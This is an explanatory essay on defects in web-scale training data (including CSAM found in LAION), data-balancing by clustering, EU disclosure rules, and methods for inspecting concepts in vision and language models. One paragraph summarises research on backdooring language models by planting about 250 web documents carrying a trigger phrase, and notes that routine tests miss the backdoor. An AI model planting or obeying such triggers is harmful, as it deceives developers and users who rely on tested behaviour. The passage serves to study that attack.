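In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) that the LAION index included child sexual abuse material. According to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023), the team found more than 3,200 suspected images, and reviewers later confirmed over 1,000 of them. Roughly one image in 1.8 million was suspected, so someone who checked 100,000 random images would have had about a 5% chance of seeing at least one.

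According to the Stanford report quoted by 404 Media, a model may be able to produce abusive images by combining what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity, so deleting the illegal pictures doesn't remove the danger. The report says that the illegal pictures probably still have some influence on trained models, and that repeated copies are especially harmful because they reinforce images of specific victims.

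LAION, the non-profit behind the index, withdrew it at once. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION released a cleaned version eight months later, after working with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the UK. The cleaned version didn't change the copies that others had already downloaded or the models already trained on them. Developers can match new files against databases of known abuse images, but those databases contain only what a person has already identified.

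### How other defects affect concepts

Duplicates distort the co-occurrence counts. In the earlier table of 40 photographs, the ratio to chance was 1.2 for fork and plate but 0.4 for fork and boat, which appeared together in only one photograph. If the collection contained ten copies of that photograph, each giving the same two crops, the ratio would rise to 1.36 for fork and boat and fall to 0.77 for fork and plate, so forks would be more strongly associated with boats than with plates.

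Near-copies of images are common on the web. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) started with 1.2 billion web images that had already passed a simple check for duplicates. They then ran a stronger check for near-copies and also removed images resembling those in their test sets, which left 743 million.

Web collections also show some people and places much more than others. Vo and colleagues trained a model on the 743 million images and tested it on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from 54 countries. The model recognised 89.8% of the objects in high-income homes but only 65.4% of those in low-income homes. If a collection has many electric stoves and few cooking fires, a network gets little evidence that fires, like stoves, appear with pots and food. An annotator might notice how few fires there are, but only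 if they know how people cook elsewhere.

Someone can also plant examples on purpose, since anyone can publish a web page. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which make a language model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. In the main experiments, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. Planting 250 documents was enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

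The larger models also trained on far more ordinary text, but this didn't weaken the effect. A plausible explanation is that the phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the planted documents provide nearly all the evidence about what follows it. Routine tests would miss the backdoor because they don't contain the phrase. But gibberish is a fairly mild result, and the experiments didn't cover image models or the largest language models. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so human involvement is not a complete defence.

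Content made by AI models is harder to spot than a corrupted file because it often looks like good data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first and overall quality falls later. Chance alone can make rare cases disappear. If one picture in 1,000 shows a hand loom, a set of 1,000 generated pictures has a 37% chance of containing no looms, and a model trained only on that set can't learn what they look like. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that errors stay limited if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. Web collections are closer to the case where generated data is added.

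EU rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The marks should help developers filter it out, but only where the makers of the AI tools comply.

### Balancing a collection by clustering

Nobody can look at every picture, so developers use algorithms to select them. DINOv3's developers chose part of their data with Vo and colleagues' clustering method, which reduces the share of common subjects. *MarineSet* (2026) applies the same method to underwater sound.

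Vo and colleagues first excluded unsafe websites, filtered out sexual content, blurred faces and removed duplicates. They then computed a vector for every remaining image, using a network trained on ImageNet's images without their labels.

Running k-means and taking the same number of images from each cluster would not balance the dataset, because k-means gives common subjects more clusters. When Vo and colleagues divided their images into 10,000 clusters, 300 of the clusters showed websites, so equal sampling would still have selected far too many website images.

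They explain why with an example of points on a line. Suppose 5,000 points lie evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two lie at 2 and two at 3, and k-means has to form three clusters. Placing the centres at 1, 2 and 3 would keep the groups separate, and the squared distances from points to their centres would total 16.7. Splitting the large group between centres at 0.95 and 1.05 reduces that to 4.2, and merging the four rare points around a centre at 2.5 adds 1, for a total of 5.2. Because k-means minimises this total, it splits the common group and merges the two rare ones.

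The solution is to cluster the cluster centres. Each centre counts as one point in the second round, however many images it represents, so common subjects have less weight. In theory, if the images have density p in a space with d dimensions, the centres have a density proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

In two dimensions, an area 16 times as crowded as another gets four times as many cluster centres after one round of clustering and twice as many after two. Each round has less effect in higher dimensions, so Vo and colleagues also repeat the clustering within a level, using only a few points near each centre. Their main run grouped the 743 million images into 10 million clusters, then grouped those into 500,000, 50,000 and finally 10,000.

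Sampling starts with the top-level clusters. To select N images from clusters of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, the algorithm finds the number n that brings

Σ min(n, sⱼ)

closest to N. It assigns n images to each large cluster, takes smaller clusters whole, and then repeats the calculation for the clusters inside each one.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 images has four top-level clusters and the target is 1,000 images. The right value of n is 400, because 400 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 1,000.

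| Cluster | Images in the pool | Share of the pool | Images selected | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 8,000 | 80% | 400 | 40% |
| Beaches | 1,800 | 18% | 400 | 40% |
| Hand looms | 100 | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| "Image not available" notices | 100 | 1% | 100 | 10% |

A random sample would contain about 10 looms and 10 notices. Balancing keeps all 100 looms, which gives the network a much better chance of learning what a loom is. But it also keeps all 100 notices, because the algorithm uses only vectors and cluster sizes, which don't distinguish a rare craft from a common website fault. Removing duplicates beforehand would help if the notices were identical, but not if they came in a hundred designs.

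### What balancing can and cannot detect

Balancing can show that a subject takes up too much of a collection. This helps with rare subjects, as it did for DINOv3. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the iNaturalist 2018 species benchmark rose from 72.2% with the whole pool to 80.6% with 100 million selected images. But a common subject may still be useful. Nine of the 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. Their share fell from 5% of the pool to 0.6% of the selection, and segmentation on ADE20k, which contains many such scenes, fell from 50.0 to 48.9 mIoU.

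The method can't add data that the pool lacks. On Dollar Street, accuracy for low-income homes rose by only 1.3 points, to 66.7%, so most of the gap with higher-income homes remained.

The balancing method also depends on the vectors it starts with. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, a smaller model scored 46.9% after training on the unselected pool and 66.4% after training on the balanced selection. When the vectors for clustering came from a network trained on the unselected pool instead of ImageNet, the score was 39.6%, lower than with no balancing. So this method, too, relies on the choices people made in building ImageNet.

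Balancing doesn't always help, even with a specialist model's vectors. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 350 million small images of tissue. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 79.8% with the balanced selection and 79.9% with all the images. The selection was still uneven because the smallest clusters had run out of images during sampling. Accuracy rose to 82.0% when every training batch also contained equal numbers of images from each top-level cluster.

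Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't judge the quality of individual images. An abusive picture may be grouped with ordinary family photographs, and a realistic generated image of a dog with photographs of real dogs. Planted documents that resemble one another could form a small cluster, and the algorithm would keep all of it.

Developers can add rules for particular kinds of junk, but only after somebody notices it. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes a selection method that favours images whose pixels are hard to reconstruct. Pictures full of text can also be hard to reconstruct, although they show little of the world, so the researchers added a filter that removes many images with little colour variation.

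Clustering makes human inspection much faster. Looking at each of the 743 million images for one second would take about 206,000 hours. Spending a minute on a few examples from each of the 10,000 top-level clusters would take 167 hours. That would probably be enough to find a cluster of error notices, but not to find a few thousand illegal images scattered across the collection.

### What developers have to disclose

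The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content, using the European Commission's template, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the template also covers how the developer detected and removed illegal content. The Commission won't audit the individual items in a collection.

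Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that, before enforcement began, some open-source providers had published detailed summaries of their training data, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests are a preliminary step before formal proceedings.

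The duty may not cover many of the vision models described here. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A backbone such as DINOv3 outputs only vectors, so it probably falls outside that definition. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a high-level description of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data, but it also applies only to generative AI.

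Lao's proposed checklist would also cover backbones and the methods built on them, but it is voluntary. After a discovery like Thiel's, any of these disclosures could help people find out which models had trained on the affected collection. They would still have to inspect a model to learn how the data changed its concepts.

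## How can people inspect and correct concepts they did not define?

When a hospital labels photographs of moles "malignant" or "benign", it chooses the categories before training, so everyone knows what the model's output is supposed to mean. With a self-supervised model, people have to find out after training which concepts it has formed and whether any of them will cause problems.

### Testing for a concept with a probe

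Because a linear probe needs labelled examples, it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

A probe may also stop working when the setting changes. A probe for "dog" fitted to indoor photographs learns the direction in which vectors move when a dog is present, but that direction may be different outdoors. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) compares a concept's directions across contexts using cosine similarity. Earlier theories predicted a similarity of 1 in fully trained networks, but real networks seldom reach it, and the mismatch affects how many errors a probe makes in a new context. A good score on indoor photographs is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work outdoors.

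### Listing concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. The single numbers in a model's vectors often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. An SAE instead rewrites each vector x as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

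Each entry of z measures how active one feature is. In the basic version, σ sets negative entries to zero. The second equation adds up the active features to rebuild the vector as x̂. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

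Researchers first developed SAEs for language models and later applied them to vision models. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on DINOv2's patch vectors. The SAE described each 768-number vector with about eight features from a list of 32,000, and preserved more than 88% of the variation in the vectors. People can name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active.

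Some of the features were familiar, such as object boundaries, which were important for segmentation. Others probably would not have been on anyone's list. For classification, DINOv2's vectors contain features that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere", which are active everywhere in a picture except on the object. Someone who saw only the active patches around a husky might name such a feature "snow".

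The penalty for using many features can also hide a concept. Suppose a model represents "husky" as (1, 0) and "snow" as (0, 1), and a photograph of a husky in snow has the vector (0.8, 0.6). An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly from the two separate features, with activities of 0.8 and 0.6, or from a single "husky in snow" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activity of 1. If the penalty is the sum of the activities, it is 1.4 for the separate features and 1 for the merged one. When huskies nearly always appear in snow, training therefore favours the merged feature, even though the model represents the two concepts separately.

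### How far to trust the names

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, note that researchers still judge vision SAEs mostly by selected examples and indirect measures. Neither reliably shows what share of features people can name correctly. Some common measures can't distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights.

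Klotz and colleagues instead compared features with human annotations of the same pictures. They scored each match with F1, treating a feature as either active or inactive in each picture. A concept may be spread over several features, so their method builds a small group of features. Suppose 10 pictures in a collection show huskies, six of them adults and four puppies. One feature is active only on the adults and another only on the puppies. The first feature alone has an F1 score of 0.75, but the two together score 1.

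A feature can score well through co-occurrence alone. For example, a snow feature would match the label "husky" well in a collection where huskies are always in snow. To test for this, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one picture and striped in the other. A feature that represents stripes should become active when the stripes appear. Longer feature lists matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this second test, so moderate lengths worked best. A name based only on the pictures that activate a feature most strongly is best treated as a guess until someone has changed the picture and checked the response.

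SAEs can also produce different features on each training run. Fel and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring every feature to be a mixture of real patch vectors. They also found signs that DINOv2's concepts are not simply separate directions. A patch might be better described by how close it is to several typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. If so, any list of directions would only approximate the concepts.

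### Describing pictures in words

Another approach is to have a model propose concepts that people can read. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) had Qwen3-VL, a model that writes text about images, write 16 descriptions of each unlabelled picture. CLIP then scored how well each description matched its own picture compared with the other pictures in the batch. A description of a bird's wing bars therefore scores higher than "small bird, blurred background", which fits many pictures. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL to produce higher-scoring descriptions and repeated the process ten times.

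Researchers trained a model on 1,300 nature photographs, then used its descriptions to represent pictures from eight datasets, including galaxies and medical scans. Averaged across the datasets, a simple classifier using these descriptions was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of four earlier concept-based methods for each dataset.

The medical test shows how readable concepts can help people correct a model. In a collection of nearly 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, many benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. S²COPE produced concepts such as "orange circular marker", although no one had specified the patches in advance. Xiang and colleagues used these concepts to flag 6,463 training images, about 95% of which had patches. They then removed the flagged images and retrained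 the classifier.

To measure the effect, the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. The patches made it misclassify 74.9% of these photographs before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards, so a patch could still hide most of these cancers from the classifier. The method also relied on people more than its name suggests. The researchers chose which concepts to filter on by using records of which images came from the group with patches, and the method uses CLIP, which learned from human captions.

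S²COPE describes what is in the pictures, not what an existing backbone represents. It can show people that the pictures contain a misleading cue, but they still have to test whether their model uses it.

### Twenty huskies in the snow

After people find the concept they want, they still have to tell the model which one they mean. Suppose someone labels 20 photographs "husky", all showing huskies in snow. A classifier that detects huskies and one that detects snow would both get all 20 right. Another thousand photographs of huskies in snow wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers, and neither would photographs of kitchens labelled "not husky", because both would reject them.

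The useful photographs are those on which the possible concepts disagree.

| Further photograph | "Husky" | "Snow" | "Dog" | "Husky in snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Labrador in snow | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty snowfield | No | Yes | No | No |

Labelling the husky on grass "yes" rules out "snow" and "husky in snow". Labelling the Labrador "no" rules out "dog". These two more labels leave only "husky" among the four candidates. Labelling the snowfield alone would have ruled out only "snow".

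Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidate concepts. If the desired concept were exactly one of the 32,000 features in Fel and colleagues' list, labels on 15 ideally chosen photographs could identify it, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. But if the concept could be any division of 1,000 photographs into two groups, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and every photograph would need a label. Self-supervised training can reduce the number of labels needed by shortening the list of plausible candidates, as long as the desired concept is still on it.

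Inspection tools can help users find the photographs worth labelling. For example, a user could search for pictures where the "snow" feature is active and the "husky" feature is not. If the collection has no huskies on grass, somebody has to take such a photograph or create one by editing an existing picture.

People often don't notice that a classifier relies on the wrong feature until they see which parts of the input it uses. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which the wolves were in snow and the huskies were not. Of 27 students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had determined the predictions, only three did.

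### Drawing out judgments without labels

The same problem arises in language models with concepts such as truth. A pretrained model may represent whether a statement is true, and people would like to use that information, especially on questions they can't answer themselves. Human labels are least reliable on those questions, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the language model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe turns the model's internal vectors for these into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

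L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The hope was that few properties other than truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the objective perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all others. Both terms would then be zero, even though the probe would be detecting mentions of animals rather than truth.

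The proof doesn't establish which property a probe will learn in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked a language model whether film reviews were positive and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Two standard unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. CCS did the same in many of its runs. When the researchers instead added the opinion of a character named Alice, the methods predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever property is most prominent in the model's vectors. These methods have no labels to rule out unintended properties, whereas the husky labels at least ruled out "kitchen".

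Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that predict one another. It maximises

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The probability comes from the pretrained language model and measures how well it predicts the label yᵢ of example xᵢ from the other labelled examples. α sets the weight of this term. The last term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and helps stop the method from giving everything the same label.

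ICM typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that lower U, so that it doesn't get stuck with bad labels.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on the datasets' own labels.

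| Task | CCS probe | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

On Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM could therefore do better than the training labels by avoiding individual annotators' mistakes. In a larger experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, an assistant trained on ICM's labels matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels on average. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

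The researchers also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. They say people would still need to check whether a model has understood an instruction as intended. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods are semi-supervised if you count the whole training process, since they depend on what the model learned beforehand.

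### Tests on harder data

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the first results were too encouraging. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, they nearly matched it by taking the model's first guesses, removing contradictions, and training on the result. When they ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels to compare against wouldn't know when to stop.

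The TruthfulQA test may leak answers. The consistency rule groups answers that are either all true or all false, so if one is obviously false, the model can label the rest false without any other information about them.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets in which a feature other than truth was prominent, for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one, a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each maths problem. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, whereas changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2. In another, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

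The methods also performed poorly on rare cases. The researchers trained them on computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether they ranked safe commands above malicious ones. No method trained on this unlabelled data had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a larger language model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Even labels for an easy, unrelated task can therefore help identify truth, but not reliably.

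The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. The summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped in some tests but not others.

These results support Farquhar and colleagues' objection for a wider range of methods. But Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and had given similar accuracy. ICM might be less affected by prominent distractions, but the poem experiment gives little reason to expect it to find a concept that isn't prominent.

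### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Pointing to a concept would be easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, to predict how a container of gas will affect things outside it, a learner needs the temperature and pressure but rarely the position of each molecule. Any learner that predicts these effects efficiently should therefore form a concept like temperature. If the same is true of dogs, trees and truth, models will form these concepts without labels, and people will need only a few labels to point to them.

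Wentworth and David Lorell formalize the idea in *Natural Latents* (2025), where they ask when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. The core argument needs two conditions, which two photographs of the same dog can illustrate. First, one learner can tell the dog's breed from either photograph. Second, another learner's different concepts capture everything the photographs have in common, so once those concepts are known, seeing one photograph gives no further information about the other.

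The second learner's concepts must then determine the breed. If they did not specify whether the dog was a husky or a Labrador, seeing a husky in the first photograph would predict a husky in the second, so the photographs would still have something in common. When the conditions hold only approximately, the result does too.

But if both photographs also show snow, the same argument implies that the second learner's concepts must include snow. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that we can tell which concept a person means by "husky". Even twenty photographs of huskies in snow would not settle whether the word means the dog or the snow. The second condition is also hard to meet, because a real model may capture much of what two photographs share and still miss the breed.

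Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from dimensions that recur across vision models and from theorems on convergence between image and text networks, although those theorems depend on suitable pairs. *Natural Latents* itself describes convergence as common in practice but not yet guaranteed.

The main argument against the hypothesis is that many human concepts depend on what people want to do. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that "smartphone" was not a concept a century ago, and that early hunters probably had concepts we no longer understand. The hypothesis is most plausible for what philosophers call "natural kinds", categories that exist independently of human goals, such as the chemical elements. It is much less plausible for "vegetable" under a tariff law, or for "helpful", which depends on the person asking.

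DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features and the measured gaps between models' groups and human categories also count against a strong version of the hypothesis. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which a model may share our concept of a dog and also have thousands of concepts that we lack. The list of candidates would then be long, but it would still contain the right one.

### Where to spend human judgment

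If the hypothesis holds for a concept, experts should spend most of their time on examples that distinguish it from competing concepts. For the skin-lesion classifier, these are malignant lesions with coloured patches and benign lesions without them. A few such photographs could be more useful than thousands of typical ones. For truth, they are popular but false statements, or true statements that contradict the opinion of a character in the prompt.

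If it doesn't hold, the experts' judgments define the category, and a small set of labels can't replace them. The experts would have to label many borderline cases in every setting where people will use the model, and again whenever the purpose changes. Where experts disagree about what counts as "helpful", developers would have to decide whose judgment to use.

To get some idea of whether a model already has a concept or is learning it from labels, developers can add labels and see whether the model keeps getting more accurate at separating examples. If accuracy levels off after a few well-chosen labels, the model probably had the concept already. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, training on more than ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while most of the unsupervised methods gained little or nothing from the extra data, so the additional labels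 were probably teaching the models something new.
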